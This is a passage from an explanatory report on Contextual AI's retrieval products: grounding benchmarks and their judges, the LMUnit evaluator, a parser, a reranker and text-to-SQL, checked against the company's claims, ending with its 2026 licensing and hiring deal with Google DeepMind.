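The GLM still leads, although its margin over Claude falls from 8.6 points to 6.1. It was also at a slight disadvantage because the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Jacovi and colleagues found that judges scored their own answers about 3% higher on average. But developers can see the public requests and could tune a model to them. There is no sign that Contextual AI did this, but a score on the private half would have been stronger evidence.

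The judges also make many mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues compared them with human labels on 402 answers. Depending on the judge, they passed 32% to 56% of the ungrounded answers and failed 5% to 17% of the grounded ones. If they fail grounded answers at similar rates elsewhere, even a perfectly grounded model would score only about 89%, close to the GLM's 88%. The remaining 12% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the GLM's answers were not supported by the sources.

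Within about three months, a general model had nearly erased the specialized GLM's lead on the benchmark Contextual AI had used to promote it. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%.

In December 2025 Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the requests but changed the judging instructions and used two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, as judges. Scores under the new system were much lower:

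| Model | Grounding score, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |

The GLM is not among the 15 models tested, and its 88% score can't be compared with these figures. The new judges wrongly rejected 17% and 27% of the grounded answers in their own trial, so a model that gave only grounded answers would now score about 78%. The results are also a year old, and newer models have come out since.

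These results do offer some support for Contextual AI's view that groundedness needs specific training. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on another test in the set, which measures answering from memory, against 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was worse at keeping to a document. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5 on grounding. A customer who switches to a newer general model can't assume it will follow the company's files more closely.

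Contextual AI also reported that the GLM beat leading models on four private datasets based on customers' work. The company chose examples that models often get wrong, and its scoring gave extra credit for questions that rival models got wrong. That is a reasonable way to find differences between strong models, but outsiders can't check the result.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

A benchmark score can't tell a technician whether one particular answer is safe to use. For that, Contextual AI had its groundedness check, which Singh describes as testing atomic claims, each stating a single fact. In the pump example, suppose the generator has the service bulletin and section 4.2 of the manual, and writes:

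"With a steel gasket, tighten the housing bolts to 60 Nm in a cross pattern. The manual's 45 Nm does not apply. Retighten the bolts after 50 hours of use."

The check could split this into four claims:

| Claim | Closest passage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a steel gasket, the housing bolts need 60 Nm | Bulletin: "tighten casing screws to 60 Nm" | Supported |
| The manual's 45 Nm does not apply with this gasket | Bulletin: "not 45" | Supported |
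| The bolts should be tightened in a cross pattern | Section 4.2: "in a cross pattern" | Supported |
| The bolts need retightening after 50 hours | None | Unsupported |

Three of the four claims have support, so a simple groundedness score would be 75%. Under FACTS, the whole answer would fail. Separate results for each claim are more useful to the technician, who can follow the first three instructions and look into the fourth. The advice about retightening may well be good practice, but the two passages don't support it.

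The split has to be done carefully, because if the first claim loses the words "with a steel gasket", it becomes a general statement that the bolts need 60 Nm, which section 4.2 contradicts. Checking claims one at a time can also miss a false link between two true facts, as in the solar example. The check covers only what the answer contains, so an answer that mentioned only the cross pattern and left out the gasket's effect on the torque would get full marks.

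Singh wrote that the check agreed well with human reviewers and was good at detecting hallucinations, but gave no figures. Figures would be useful given the error rates of the FACTS judges, though those judges had a harder task because they worked with much longer texts and assessed whole answers at once.

### Grounded answers can be false

A grounded answer can still be false, because the supplied text may be wrong. If a parser turns the bulletin's 60 Nm into 80, an answer of 80 Nm is grounded and cited but false. If a general model had learned the correct figure elsewhere and answered 60 Nm, its answer would be correct but ungrounded, and the FACTS judges should fail it. Jacovi and colleagues say explicitly that a model must not use outside knowledge, even where that knowledge conflicts with the document.

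A high FACTS score shows only that a model repeats its sources faithfully. VentureBeat nevertheless described FACTS as a benchmark for "truthfulness" and reported Contextual AI's claim to the highest factual accuracy in the industry. The benchmark's own term, "factuality score", encourages that interpretation.

Someone still has to notice an error before it can be fixed. But a business can fix it more easily if it came from a cited document than if it came from the model's memory, because the citation shows which document to correct.

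### Unit tests in plain language

Besides being grounded in its sources, an answer may need to be complete, brief or suited to a particular reader. Contextual AI trained a model, LMUnit, to score answers on any such quality. Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, including Kiela and Singh, borrowed the idea from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small part of a program (*LMUnit*, 2024).

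A natural-language unit test is a question about one quality of an answer. A global test, such as "Does the response maintain a formal style?", applies to every answer. A targeted test applies to the answer to one user request. For the pump, it might be "Does the response give the torque for a steel gasket?" LMUnit takes the request, the answer and the test, and scores the answer from 1 to 5. Developers can combine the scores from several tests and give some more weight.

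LMUnit does not simply pick the most likely whole number. It assigns a probability P(k) to each possible score k and takes the average:

ŷ = sum over k of k × P(k)

If LMUnit assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the final score is 0.6 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.1. This lets it distinguish between two answers that would both round to 4. When the researchers used the single most likely score instead, LMUnit's average over six benchmarks fell from 81.7 to 75.6.

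### How LMUnit learned to score

The training combined three losses with equal weight:

- **Imitation.** LMUnit learns to predict the text of example explanations and scores, using the ordinary next-token loss.
- **Rating.** If the correct score is y, the loss is (y − ŷ)². For a correct score of 5 and a prediction of 4.1, it is 0.81.
- **Preference.** If people preferred the first of two answers, the loss is −ln σ(ŷ₁ − ŷ₂), where σ is the logistic function. With scores of 4.1 and 2.1 it is 0.13, but it would be 2.13 if people had preferred the second answer. For a tie, the loss is the squared difference between the two scores.

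The team could therefore train on both ratings and comparisons, which usually come in separate datasets. It used about 60,000 existing examples and 24,000 new ones, for which language models wrote tests for a request and then answers that met them to different degrees. In one experiment with the 70-billion-parameter version, adding synthetic examples with detailed scoring guides raised the average score by 3.5 points, while adding the rating and preference losses to plain imitation raised it by only 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter version gained more from the added losses.

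### LMUnit's results

FLASK and BiGGen Bench measure the correlation between a model's scores and human ratings of specific skills, reported here multiplied by 100. RewardBench and LFQA measure how often a model chooses the same answer as people do, and InfoBench measures whether it correctly identifies if an answer followed instructions.

| Benchmark | LMUnit 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
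| FLASK | 72.0 | 69.0 | 67.3 |
| BiGGen Bench | 67.7 | 65.0 | 61.8 |
| RewardBench | 91.6 | 84.6 | 84.2 |
| LFQA | 76.2 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| InfoBench | 89.0 | 92.8 | 91.6 |

LMUnit did best on the detailed ratings it was designed for and had a clear lead on RewardBench. Singh's post claimed that it also matched or beat both rivals on InfoBench, but these figures contradict that.

LMUnit's FLASK and BiGGen Bench results also depended on the scoring guide and reference answer included in the tests. With only the question, its scores dropped to 67.2 and 61.0. A company that checks live answers can write a scoring guide in advance but will rarely have a reference answer, so its results may be closer to the lower scores.

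Contextual AI advertised a higher RewardBench score, 93.5%. To reach it, Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced one general test with eight and adjusted the tests' weights using half of the benchmark. LMUnit scored 93.4% on the other half with the same weights, but the researchers did not expect them to carry over to other uses. With a test tailored to each category of the harder RewardBench 2, the best version of LMUnit scored 82.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 77.5. These comparisons date from 2025 or earlier.

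Two of the paper's findings show weaknesses in the product. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote eight targeted tests for each question, accuracy on RewardBench was 81.8%, compared with 91.0% for eight global tests. Good targeted tests seem to need a person who knows the subject, which limits how many a company can afford. LMUnit can write out its reasons before it gives a score, but doing so lowered its average on three benchmarks from 77.1 to 70.0. Further training recovered only about one point, so users had to give up some performance to get an explanation.

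### How the scores served evaluation

The tests also helped human reviewers agree. In one study, 15 experienced annotators compared answers to 20 questions. Those who only picked the better answer had a kappa of 0.04, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those who first worked through unit tests reached 0.52. The improvement took considerable work, since experienced annotators had written four to eight tests for each question.

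In a second study, 16 researchers and engineers used LMUnit alongside ordinary language-model judges for a day or two. They identified an average of 7.4 types of error with LMUnit and 3.2 with the other judges, and all 16 preferred LMUnit. These averages don't show whether LMUnit helped them find more real errors, but some of their reports were specific. One participant had suspected gaps in a system's training data. The test results showed that the system did well on summaries but gave generic answers to questions that needed analysis or calculation, so the team added examples of those questions to the training data.

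Contextual AI used LMUnit in its own testing and, according to its *Introducing LMUnit*, on tens of thousands of answers for its customers. A developer could run the same tests after every change to a system and see which qualities had improved or declined. In July 2025 the company released the model openly, in versions based on Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B.

If LMUnit also supplied rewards for the GLM's training, its scores could overstate how much the GLM improved for users. Training on those rewards would favor answers that LMUnit scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

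## The platform from January 2025: documents, search, databases and agents

Contextual AI made its platform generally available on January 15, 2025, about five months after the Series A. Until then it had developed the product with "design partners", companies that help shape a product by using it before it is finished. In Cerebral Valley's *Build specialized RAG agents with Contextual AI* (2025), Kiela said the company focused on finance, technology, engineering and professional services because its partners came from those fields. Contextual AI wanted to handle questions that need a specialist, and he conceded that some competitors were probably good enough for a question like "Who is our 401k provider?" (a 401k is an American retirement account).

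Companies often came to Contextual AI after building their own RAG system. Kiela said a team could reach 90% on its own demonstration questions and then find the system far from usable once staff tried it. Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, thought Contextual AI would struggle to convince customers for a similar reason. He said in SiliconANGLE's *Contextual AI launches RAG 2.0 platform* (2025) that businesses already used agents widely for low-value tasks but were "skeptical and nervous" about trusting them with more important ones.

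### Parsing with section headings

Contextual AI sold its document parser both within the platform and separately. The separate version launched on May 14, 2025, according to Product Hunt's *Document Parser by Contextual AI* (2025). *Introducing the Document Parser for RAG*, by Mahajan, Hogan and Sinha, describes a pipeline in which optical character recognition turns images of letters into text, models that handle both images and text describe charts and diagrams, and separate tools extract tables. The parser then infers the document's outline, meaning which subsections belong to which sections.

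The parser can return a document as one long text, a separate text for each page, or a list of blocks in reading order. Each block is a heading, a passage of text, a table or a figure, and includes references to the headings above it, which developers can use to attach section titles to every chunk. The parser can also split a very large table and repeat the column headers in each piece. For tables, it gives a confidence level and the content's location on the page, so a person can check doubtful values.

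Section titles restore some of the context that chunks lose when a document is split. In the pump example, the chunk "tighten casing screws to 60 Nm, not 45" is dangerous without the words "P-40 with metal seal". If those words are the section title, labeling the chunk with the title restores them. A section title would probably also have helped with the passage in Leung and colleagues' system that began with "the country" and never named the Philippines.

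Contextual AI tested the labels on more than 70 annual and quarterly reports of American companies, totaling over 6,500 pages. The share of correct answers rose from 69.2% to 84.0%. The comparison included fixed-length chunks, chunks split at section headings, and chunks split at headings with the titles attached. If 69.2% is the score for fixed-length chunks, some of the gain came from better splitting rather than from the labels.

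The labels also make a new kind of error possible. If a parser mistakes a line of bold text for a heading, it will attach the wrong title to everything below it, and the confidence levels for tables won't reveal the mistake. Contextual AI soon had a competitor in this area. LandingAI's *ADE Section* describes a tool that also infers a document's hierarchy from parsed text.

### Several retrievers and a reranker that takes instructions

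Contextual AI searched documents with what Singh calls a "mixture of retrievers". Much of the search ran on Elasticsearch, a search engine from Elastic. For each question, the system could send a keyword search using the BM25 formula and an embedding search in a single request. It then passed the candidates to the reranker.

According to Elastic's customer page, Contextual AI's largest single collection had about 14 million chunks from more than 60,000 documents, although the page also mentions collections of 22 million. It lists accuracy as 65% to 75% for typical RAG systems and "90%+" for Contextual AI's, but doesn't name a test, so the comparison has little value.

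With so many chunks, dozens of near-duplicates can compete for a place among the candidates, and some may contradict each other. To address this, Contextual AI released a reranker on March 11, 2025, which it called the first to follow instructions (Contextual AI, 2025). The reranker takes an instruction in ordinary language along with the question and the candidate passages. *Introducing the world’s first instruction-following reranker* gives the example "Prioritize internal sales documents over market analysis reports." The pump maker might write, "Service bulletins supersede manuals."

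The company tested instructions about date, document type, source and other metadata. The reranker doesn't have today's date, so an instruction to prefer documents from "this year" may fail unless the developer names the year. A general preference for new documents can also be wrong, because an old bulletin may still apply while a newer brochure contains an outdated figure. The reranker can't detect this unless the instruction or the passages make it clear.

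Later in 2025 Contextual AI released the weights of a second version in three sizes, with about 1, 2 and 6 billion parameters. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on their own computers. The model card for the largest lists more than 100 languages and inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Halal and Agrawal called this open-sourcing in *Open-Sourcing Reranker v2*, but the license in their *Contextual AI Reranker v2 1B* (2025) allows only non-commercial use. A business that wanted to use the 1-billion-parameter model in a product would have needed the paid service or a separate agreement.

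The company also published its three test sets for instructions, so outsiders could repeat those tests. On them, all three sizes of the new reranker beat every other reranker the company tried. On the full versions of two standard retrieval benchmarks, the new reranker only matched the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 rerankers. It came first on a smaller selection from the same benchmarks made by Halal and Agrawal, who kept only datasets where people ask questions and the documents contain answers. That selection is sensible for RAG, since the full benchmarks include tasks such as spotting duplicate questions, but the company was choosing datasets to test its own product.

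Competitors soon made similar claims. MongoDB promoted its Voyage rerankers as able to follow instructions, and ZeroEntropy's *Introducing zerank-2* (2025) announced "the world's best reranker" that November. Each company relied on its own comparisons, so buyers would have had to test the models on their own documents.

### From a question to a database query

Finding a passage in a document doesn't answer every question. If the pump maker's sales director asks which five customers ordered the most P-40 pumps last quarter, someone has to calculate the answer from a database of orders. Databases of this type take instructions in a language called SQL. A text-to-SQL system turns the question into an SQL query and runs it.

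Agrawal and Nguyen, in *Open-Sourcing the Best Local Text-to-SQL System*, describe Contextual AI's version, Contextual-SQL. Its main idea is to write many queries and choose one:

1. The system gives a language model the question and a description of the database, with the name of every table and column, some sample values, and the links between tables. It adds one example of a question with its query.
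2. The model writes a batch of queries, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The system repeats this with other examples. In one experiment, 32 examples with 32 queries each gave 1,024 candidates.
4. It runs the candidates and discards any that cause an error.
5. It scores the rest and returns the best one.

This works because the correct query is often in the pool even when the model's first attempt is wrong. The difficulty is recognizing it. A simple method is to take a majority vote over the results, but Contextual AI got better choices by training a reward model, based on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, to estimate whether a query and its output are correct. In each training example, the reward model had to pick the one correct query from a group of 16. The other 15 were the wrong queries to which the generator had assigned the highest probability, so the reward model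 learned to spot plausible mistakes.

The final score also takes into account how probable the query was according to the model that wrote it:

score = α × (reward) + (1 − α) × ln P(query | question)

Agrawal and Nguyen tried different values of α and settled on 0.4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that query A adds up the pumps each customer ordered and query B counts each customer's orders, which is wrong because one order can contain many pumps. The generator gave A a probability of 0.05 and B a probability of 0.08. The reward model puts the chance of being correct at 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B. Taking the logarithm of that chance as the reward, the scores are

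A: 0.4 × ln 0.8 + 0.6 × ln 0.05 = −0.09 − 1.80 = −1.89

B: 0.4 × ln 0.1 + 0.6 × ln 0.08 = −0.92 − 1.52 = −2.44

The system picks A, although the generator preferred B.

If it had picked B, the director would have received a list of five customers with no sign of a problem. A wrong query that runs without error is harder to catch than a wrong sentence with a citation, because a reader has to understand SQL to check the query. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the system may write hundreds of queries to answer one question.

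Agrawal and Nguyen acknowledged that customers' databases, with their thousands of columns and messy data, were much harder than the benchmark's. On Spider 2.0, a test closer to such conditions, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered only 10.1% of questions correctly, compared with 86.6% on its predecessor. Those scores are old, but they explain why Contextual AI described its system as a foundation and not a finished solution.

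### The January 2025 results

Singh's launch post reported four public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Contextual AI | Best competitor named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench | Extracting text, tables and reading order from difficult pages | 87.0 | LlamaParse Premium, 4.6% behind |
| BEIR | Ranking relevant documents near the top, on 14 datasets | 61.2 | Voyage-v2, 58.3 |
| BIRD | Writing SQL queries that return the correct result | 73.5% | None |
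| RAG-QA Arena | Quality of the whole system's answers, compared with answers by people | 71.2% | Cohere's search models with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 66.8% |

To produce the RAG-QA Arena score, a language model compares each answer with one written by a person. The score is the percentage of wins plus half the percentage of ties, not the percentage of correct answers. For example, a system with 60% wins and 22.4% ties would score 71.2%. Singh called the lead over the strongest competitor "a 5.4% improvement", but the two scores differ by 4.4 points, or 6.6% of the lower score.

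The setup for that test was reasonably fair. Each system retrieved 100 passages, kept the best eight and used the same instructions. Singh also limited the answers to about 60 words, because language models used as judges tend to score longer ones higher. But the company ran the test itself and chose the competitors.

BEIR was already a weak guide by then. Its designers wanted to test retrieval models on unfamiliar subjects, but developers now often train on BEIR's own training data, which defeats the purpose, said Nandan Thakur, who led that work, in a 2025 talk included in *Beyond Naive RAG*, by Husain, Clavié and colleagues. A 2.9-point lead on BEIR therefore may not carry over to a chipmaker's manuals.

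Parsing results depend heavily on who runs the test. In Contextual AI's test, its own parser ranked ahead of LlamaParse, which LlamaIndex makes. When Doulcet and colleagues at LlamaIndex later published a benchmark, a LlamaIndex parser came first.

The company presented the platform as RAG 2.0, and Singh wrote that the real breakthrough came from integrating the parts. The results don't test that claim because, like the 2024 tests of RAG 2.0, they include no comparison with the same parts trained separately. They do show that each part did well and that the whole system beat another supplier's parts combined with a general model.

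### How the BIRD record moved on

*A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs* describes BIRD, a benchmark of 12,751 pairs of questions and SQL queries for 95 databases. A system's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query. Data engineers and database students scored 92.96%.

Contextual AI's system held first place on the leaderboard in February 2025. Contextual AI's *Contextual-SQL Reward Model* gives the system's scores as 73.50% on the public development questions, which matches the January post, and 75.63% on the hidden test questions. By the time the company released the code, the system was in the top five, behind systems that relied on Gemini or GPT-4o. The company described its system as the best that a customer could run entirely on local computers. The reward model's weights came out on July 3, 2025, according to Featherless' *ContextualAI/ctx-bird-reward-250121*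 (2025).

Other systems have since outscored Contextual AI's by a wide margin. In *Agentar-Scale-SQL*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported 81.67% on the hidden test and first place that September. In a 2026 article about its own text-to-SQL model, the AI company Thinking Machines put the top score on the leaderboard at 82%. BIRD also ranks single models separately. Google Cloud explains that this ranking excludes systems that add rerankers or run several models in parallel. Google's Gemini-SQL2 led it in June 2026 with 80.04% (The Decoder), a higher score than Contextual AI's whole pipeline had achieved a year earlier.

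The leaderboard has serious faults. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found mistakes in 52.8% of a 498-question subset. One question was about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query used a figure that included kindergarten, so a system that answered the question as written would have been marked wrong.

Jin and Zhu took 100 random questions, corrected the 48 that had errors, and tested 16 openly available systems on both the original and corrected versions. Contextual-SQL fell from first place to seventh. Fourteen of its answers that had been marked correct were marked wrong after the corrections, which tied it with one other system for the most. With only 100 questions, the exact ranks are unreliable, but a fall this large suggests that some of Contextual-SQL's lead came from matching the benchmark's errors.

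A plausible explanation is that Contextual AI's reward model learned to give higher scores to queries with the same mistakes as the reference answers. Contextual AI had trained the model on BIRD's training data, and Thinking Machines found that 61.1% of a sample from that data had at least one error.

Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service lets developers fine-tune models, reported the best result on corrected questions. Its researchers removed errors from about 2,500 training examples and used them to train Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The trained model scored 92.97% by majority vote among 16 attempts. That is just above the human score, but the comparison is only approximate because the people answered the original questions.

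### Agent Composer and its reported savings

The platform had so far mostly answered questions one at a time, and Kiela wanted it to handle longer tasks. He told Cerebral Valley that ordinary RAG retrieves once, while a RAG agent first determines what information it needs. It might query a database, search documents, assess the results and search again before answering.

Contextual AI released Agent Composer, a tool for building such agents, in January 2026. Customers could start from a ready-made agent, have the software design one from a description of the job in ordinary language, or assemble the steps on screen without writing code. They could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or Contextual AI's own GLM. Prices started at $50 a month, with separate terms for large companies.

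The main design choice was to combine fixed steps with steps that the model chooses. A fixed step runs the same way every time. Contextual AI (2026) recommended fixed steps for compliance checks, data validation and approvals, and left exploratory analysis to the model. An agent that investigates pump failures might work like this (the example is invented):

1. **Fixed:** check that the sensor log is complete and belongs to the right pump.
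2. **Chosen by the model:** look for unusual readings, then search manuals, bulletins and earlier failure reports for possible causes. The model decides what to search for and when it has enough.
3. **Fixed:** compare any recommended torque with the current service bulletin.
4. **Fixed:** send the report to an engineer for approval.

The model might follow the wrong lead in step 2 and never look at the bolts. Step 3 would catch a wrong torque, because someone wrote a check for that error, but not a wrong diagnosis. More fixed steps make the agent more predictable but less able to handle a failure nobody foresaw. Kiela said customers could make every step fixed for highly critical work.

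Contextual AI said an advanced manufacturer had cut root-cause analysis, the search for the cause of a fault, from eight hours to 20 minutes. It also said a chemicals company had reduced product research from hours to minutes, a maker of test equipment generated test code in minutes instead of days, and the logistics company ShipBob resolved issues 60 times faster.

The customers measured these savings themselves. Kiela told VentureBeat that the numbers came from "customer evals, which are approximations of real-world workflows", and no independent party had checked them. The claims don't include the number of cases, the accuracy of the results or the time engineers spent checking those results. If an engineer needs three hours to confirm a 20-minute diagnosis, the whole job is 2.4 times faster instead of 24. A wrong diagnosis could also cost more than the saved time is worth.

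### Partners and customers

Elastic was a partner as well as a supplier. It made Contextual AI's models available to developers through Elasticsearch, and Contextual AI's customers could keep their data in Elastic's hosted service. Elastic presented this as a way to avoid combining tools from many different companies. Contextual AI ran mainly on Google's cloud, which some customers couldn't use because of strict data rules, so it liked that Elasticsearch could also run on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds or on a customer's own machines.

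The arrangement with Snowflake, which dated from Snowflake's 2024 investment, had a similar purpose. Contextual AI's software ran inside customers' Snowflake accounts, so they didn't have to move the data they already kept there. Contextual AI also offered the second reranker through Google's Model Garden, a catalog of models for Google Cloud customers.

In its 2026 announcement, the company named Qualcomm, Advantest, ShipBob and its investor Nvidia as customers. Advantest, which makes equipment for testing chips, gave the clearest account of how it used the technology. Keith Schaub, a vice president there, said multiple teams and some of Advantest's own customers had it, and that it saved "meaningful time" on tasks such as writing test code, but he gave no figure. A smaller customer, the patent software company ClaimWise, replaced another supplier's reranker with Contextual AI's because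 it performed better, according to Contextual AI.

### Whether companies still needed a specialist in retrieval

By 2025 some developers said RAG was dead, partly because context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had grown. If a model can read a million tokens, a company with a few hundred pages of manuals may not need a retriever. Benjamin Clavié, a retrieval researcher, replied in *Beyond Naive RAG* that even 10 million tokens is small compared with many companies' files, and that reading everything for every question is wasteful.

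The size of Contextual AI's largest collection supports Kiela's view. If each of its 14 million chunks had 200 tokens, the collection would total 2.8 billion tokens, and a 10-million-token context window would hold about 0.4% of it. Contextual AI therefore lost some of the easy cases to long context windows, but Kiela had already more or less given those up to competitors. The windows were still too small for the large technical collections his company wanted.

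Agents with simple tools were a more serious challenge. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code search files by ordinary text search, without embeddings. Clavié argued that this is still retrieval, and that only the crude version from 2023, a single search by embedding, had become obsolete. He is right about the definition, but the challenge to a company selling retrieval remains, because an agent that can try "steel gasket", find nothing useful and then try "metal seal" needs a finely tuned retriever less than a system that searches once does.

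Halal and Agrawal argued that an agent could do more with a search tool that accepts instructions, such as a preference for recent documents, than with one that accepts only a query. That is true in principle, but their tests measured the ranking, not how much the agents' final answers improved.

The best evidence on this point comes from databases, and it counts against specialized add-ons. *LuthorSQL* (2026) combined a small model trained for SQL with an agent running on Anthropic's general model Claude Opus. On BIRD questions kept out of training, Opus averaged 79.5% alone and reached 80.8% when given the small model's suggestions, a difference of little practical importance. On new questions about databases published after the models' training, Opus alone scored 97.4%, compared with 94.3% for a version that used the small model first. In *SQLsaber*, Jariwala reported 95.2% on BIRD for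 Claude Opus with just four tools. The gap between that figure and *LuthorSQL*'s BIRD scores shows how much the results depend on the questions and the setup, but neither project needed a pipeline like Contextual AI's to get a strong result.

A larger specialized model can still be worth having. Thinking Machines' model was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which were among the strongest general models when the company ran the test, and it cost 12% to 15% as much. It cost $0.56 a question, which implies about $3.70 to $4.70 for the general models, too much for a company with thousands of questions a day. A single attempt by Thinking Machines' model cost $0.035 and was correct 91.37% of the time.

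This result supports Contextual AI's tenet of "specialization over AGI". It counts against the company's other tenet, "systems over models", at least for SQL, because the trained model beat five multistep pipelines, including Contextual-SQL, by 8 to 22 points. Thinking Machines concluded that developers should train expert knowledge into the model instead of building more steps around it. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its results support it.

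Kiela replied that models had become close to a commodity and that the bottleneck was context, meaning the right information from a company's own files. He made the same case in March 2026 on *Next in Tech*, an S&P Global podcast, saying that the best models perform poorly without good context (Hanselman, 2026).

For documents, the evidence mostly supports him. Adding section titles and improving the splitting raised Contextual AI's score on its own test by almost 15 points. Leung and colleagues also made large gains without changing the model. Thakur's newer benchmark, FreshStack, uses real programming questions and recent technical documentation to avoid BEIR's problems. In 2025, retrieval models scored far below what was possible on FreshStack, no single model was best on every topic, and some popular commercial models did worse than BM25.

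But good context isn't always enough. In Thinking Machines' early experiments, 24.2% of the model's failures occurred because it didn't use information it had been given. One question came with a note that "sodium-free" meant a sodium value of 0, but the model looked for values below 5. The natural fix for that kind of error is a stronger or better trained model, which counts against the idea that models are interchangeable.

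Kiela's argument also creates a problem for his own company. If models are commodities because several suppliers offer good ones, rerankers, parsers and search engines were increasingly commodities too. Contextual AI could still sell the work of integrating them, but a customer's own engineers could attempt that too. Kiela told VentureBeat that "we'll build it ourselves" was the biggest objection he heard. He said many customers had tried and were still fixing their retrieval 12 to 18 months later. Companies that succeeded had no reason to call him, so his experience probably made the task look harder than it was. HSBC, an investor in Contextual AI, had built its research tool in-house on an OpenAI model.

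## The May 2026 agreement with Google DeepMind

Bloomberg first reported the hiring and licensing deal on May 19, 2026, and Reuters published a similar account the same day. Bloomberg Law's sources, who asked for anonymity because the information was not public, said DeepMind had agreed to pay roughly $100 million. Babu and Cai of Reuters cited a single source, who said Alphabet had paid between $80 million and $90 million. Google declined to comment, and Contextual AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

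Bloomberg reported the amount DeepMind had agreed to pay, and Reuters reported the amount Alphabet had paid, so some of the money may have been due later. Alternatively, the sources may have had different numbers.

The contract is not public, so outsiders don't know which models or code Google may use, or for how long. Babu and Cai describe Google's earlier licenses from two other startups, Character.AI and Windsurf, as non-exclusive, so those startups could still license the same technology to others. They don't say whether Contextual AI's license is also non-exclusive.

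### A license fee is not a price for the company

The reported payment is 80% to 100% of the $100 million that Contextual AI had raised in its two announced rounds, and 13% to 16% of PitchBook's $609 million estimate of its value in 2024. Because the payment is not a valuation of the company, the second comparison does not show that Contextual AI lost more than four fifths of its value in under two years.

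Google reportedly got permission to use Contextual AI's technology, along with some of its staff. Buying all of the company's shares would also have given Google its software, customer contracts and cash, and the power to decide who else could use the technology. Contextual AI's shareholders still owned the company, which had up to $100 million more in cash before tax but had lost its chief executive and much of its research staff.

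After the deal, the company was worth the payment plus any cash it already had and the value of its remaining business. With a payment of $100 million, the cash and remaining business would have had to be worth $509 million for the total to reach $609 million. That seems unlikely for a startup that had just lost so many researchers, and the 2024 estimate was probably too high already. Contextual AI was probably worth much less than $609 million by then, but the license fee isn't enough to work out how much less.

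The fee also does not include any salaries, bonuses or shares that Google offered the researchers, so the deal may have cost Google considerably more than $100 million.

Microsoft's license payment in its 2024 deal with the AI startup Inflection was also about 16% of the startup's last valuation. Microsoft paid $650 million, according to a September 2026 analysis by the National Association of Attorneys General, a body for the chief legal officers of the US states. Less than a year before the deal, Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion.

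### How investors could have taken the whole payment

Investors put $100 million into Contextual AI, $20 million in the seed round and $80 million in the Series A. Suppose, as an invented example, that they all had a right to be repaid that amount before founders and employees received anything, and that the company paid out the entire license fee, with no tax or debts to settle. The split between the two groups of investors would then depend on whether the Series A investors ranked ahead of the seed investors.

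| Amount paid out | If Series A ranks first | If both rounds rank equally | Founders and employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | Series A $80 million, seed $0 | Series A $64 million, seed $16 million | $0 |
| $90 million | Series A $80 million, seed $10 million | Series A $72 million, seed $18 million | $0 |
| $100 million | Series A $80 million, seed $20 million | Series A $80 million, seed $20 million | $0 |

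In every case, people who held ordinary shares would get nothing. If the company instead divided $90 million by ownership, the Series A investors would get only $11.8 million for their stake of about 13%. Their right to repayment would therefore be worth at least $60 million, mostly at the expense of the founders and employees.

The real outcome may have been quite different. A company that wants to stay in business needs to keep some of the money. The company's charter determines whether a license gives investors any right to repayment, and investors sometimes give up part of what they are owed so that the remaining employees have a reason to stay. Nobody outside the deal knows whether Contextual AI's investors received anything, or how much. But Inflection did use Microsoft's license money to pay off its investors, according to the American Action Forum, a policy group that favors restraint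 in antitrust enforcement.

### How an acquihire works

An acquihire is a deal in which a company hires a startup's key staff, often with a technology license, without buying the startup. Traditionally, the buyer acquired the startup's assets and hired its employees, often to salvage something from a failed business, according to the law firm Torys' article *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). In the newer version, which some lawyers call a "reverse acquihire", the buyer hires the core team and gets a non-exclusive license, and the startup keeps its technology and continues as a company.

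The buyer gets the people and the right to use what they built, without taking over the startup's offices, debts or customer contracts. The startup keeps those, but it may no longer have the staff to develop its technology further. Torys calls what remains "effectively a shell company".

Google had made much larger deals of this kind. *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal* (Cai, 2024) reports that the chatbot maker's two founders returned to Google. Google made its deal with Windsurf, which makes coding software, after OpenAI's agreement to buy the company collapsed. Google took no stake in Windsurf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Nvidia made the same kind of deal in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. In the table, the payment for Character.AI comes from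 Fortune (2026) and the figures for Groq come from Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

| Startup and buyer | Date | Reported payment | License | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Non-exclusive | Founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of staff |
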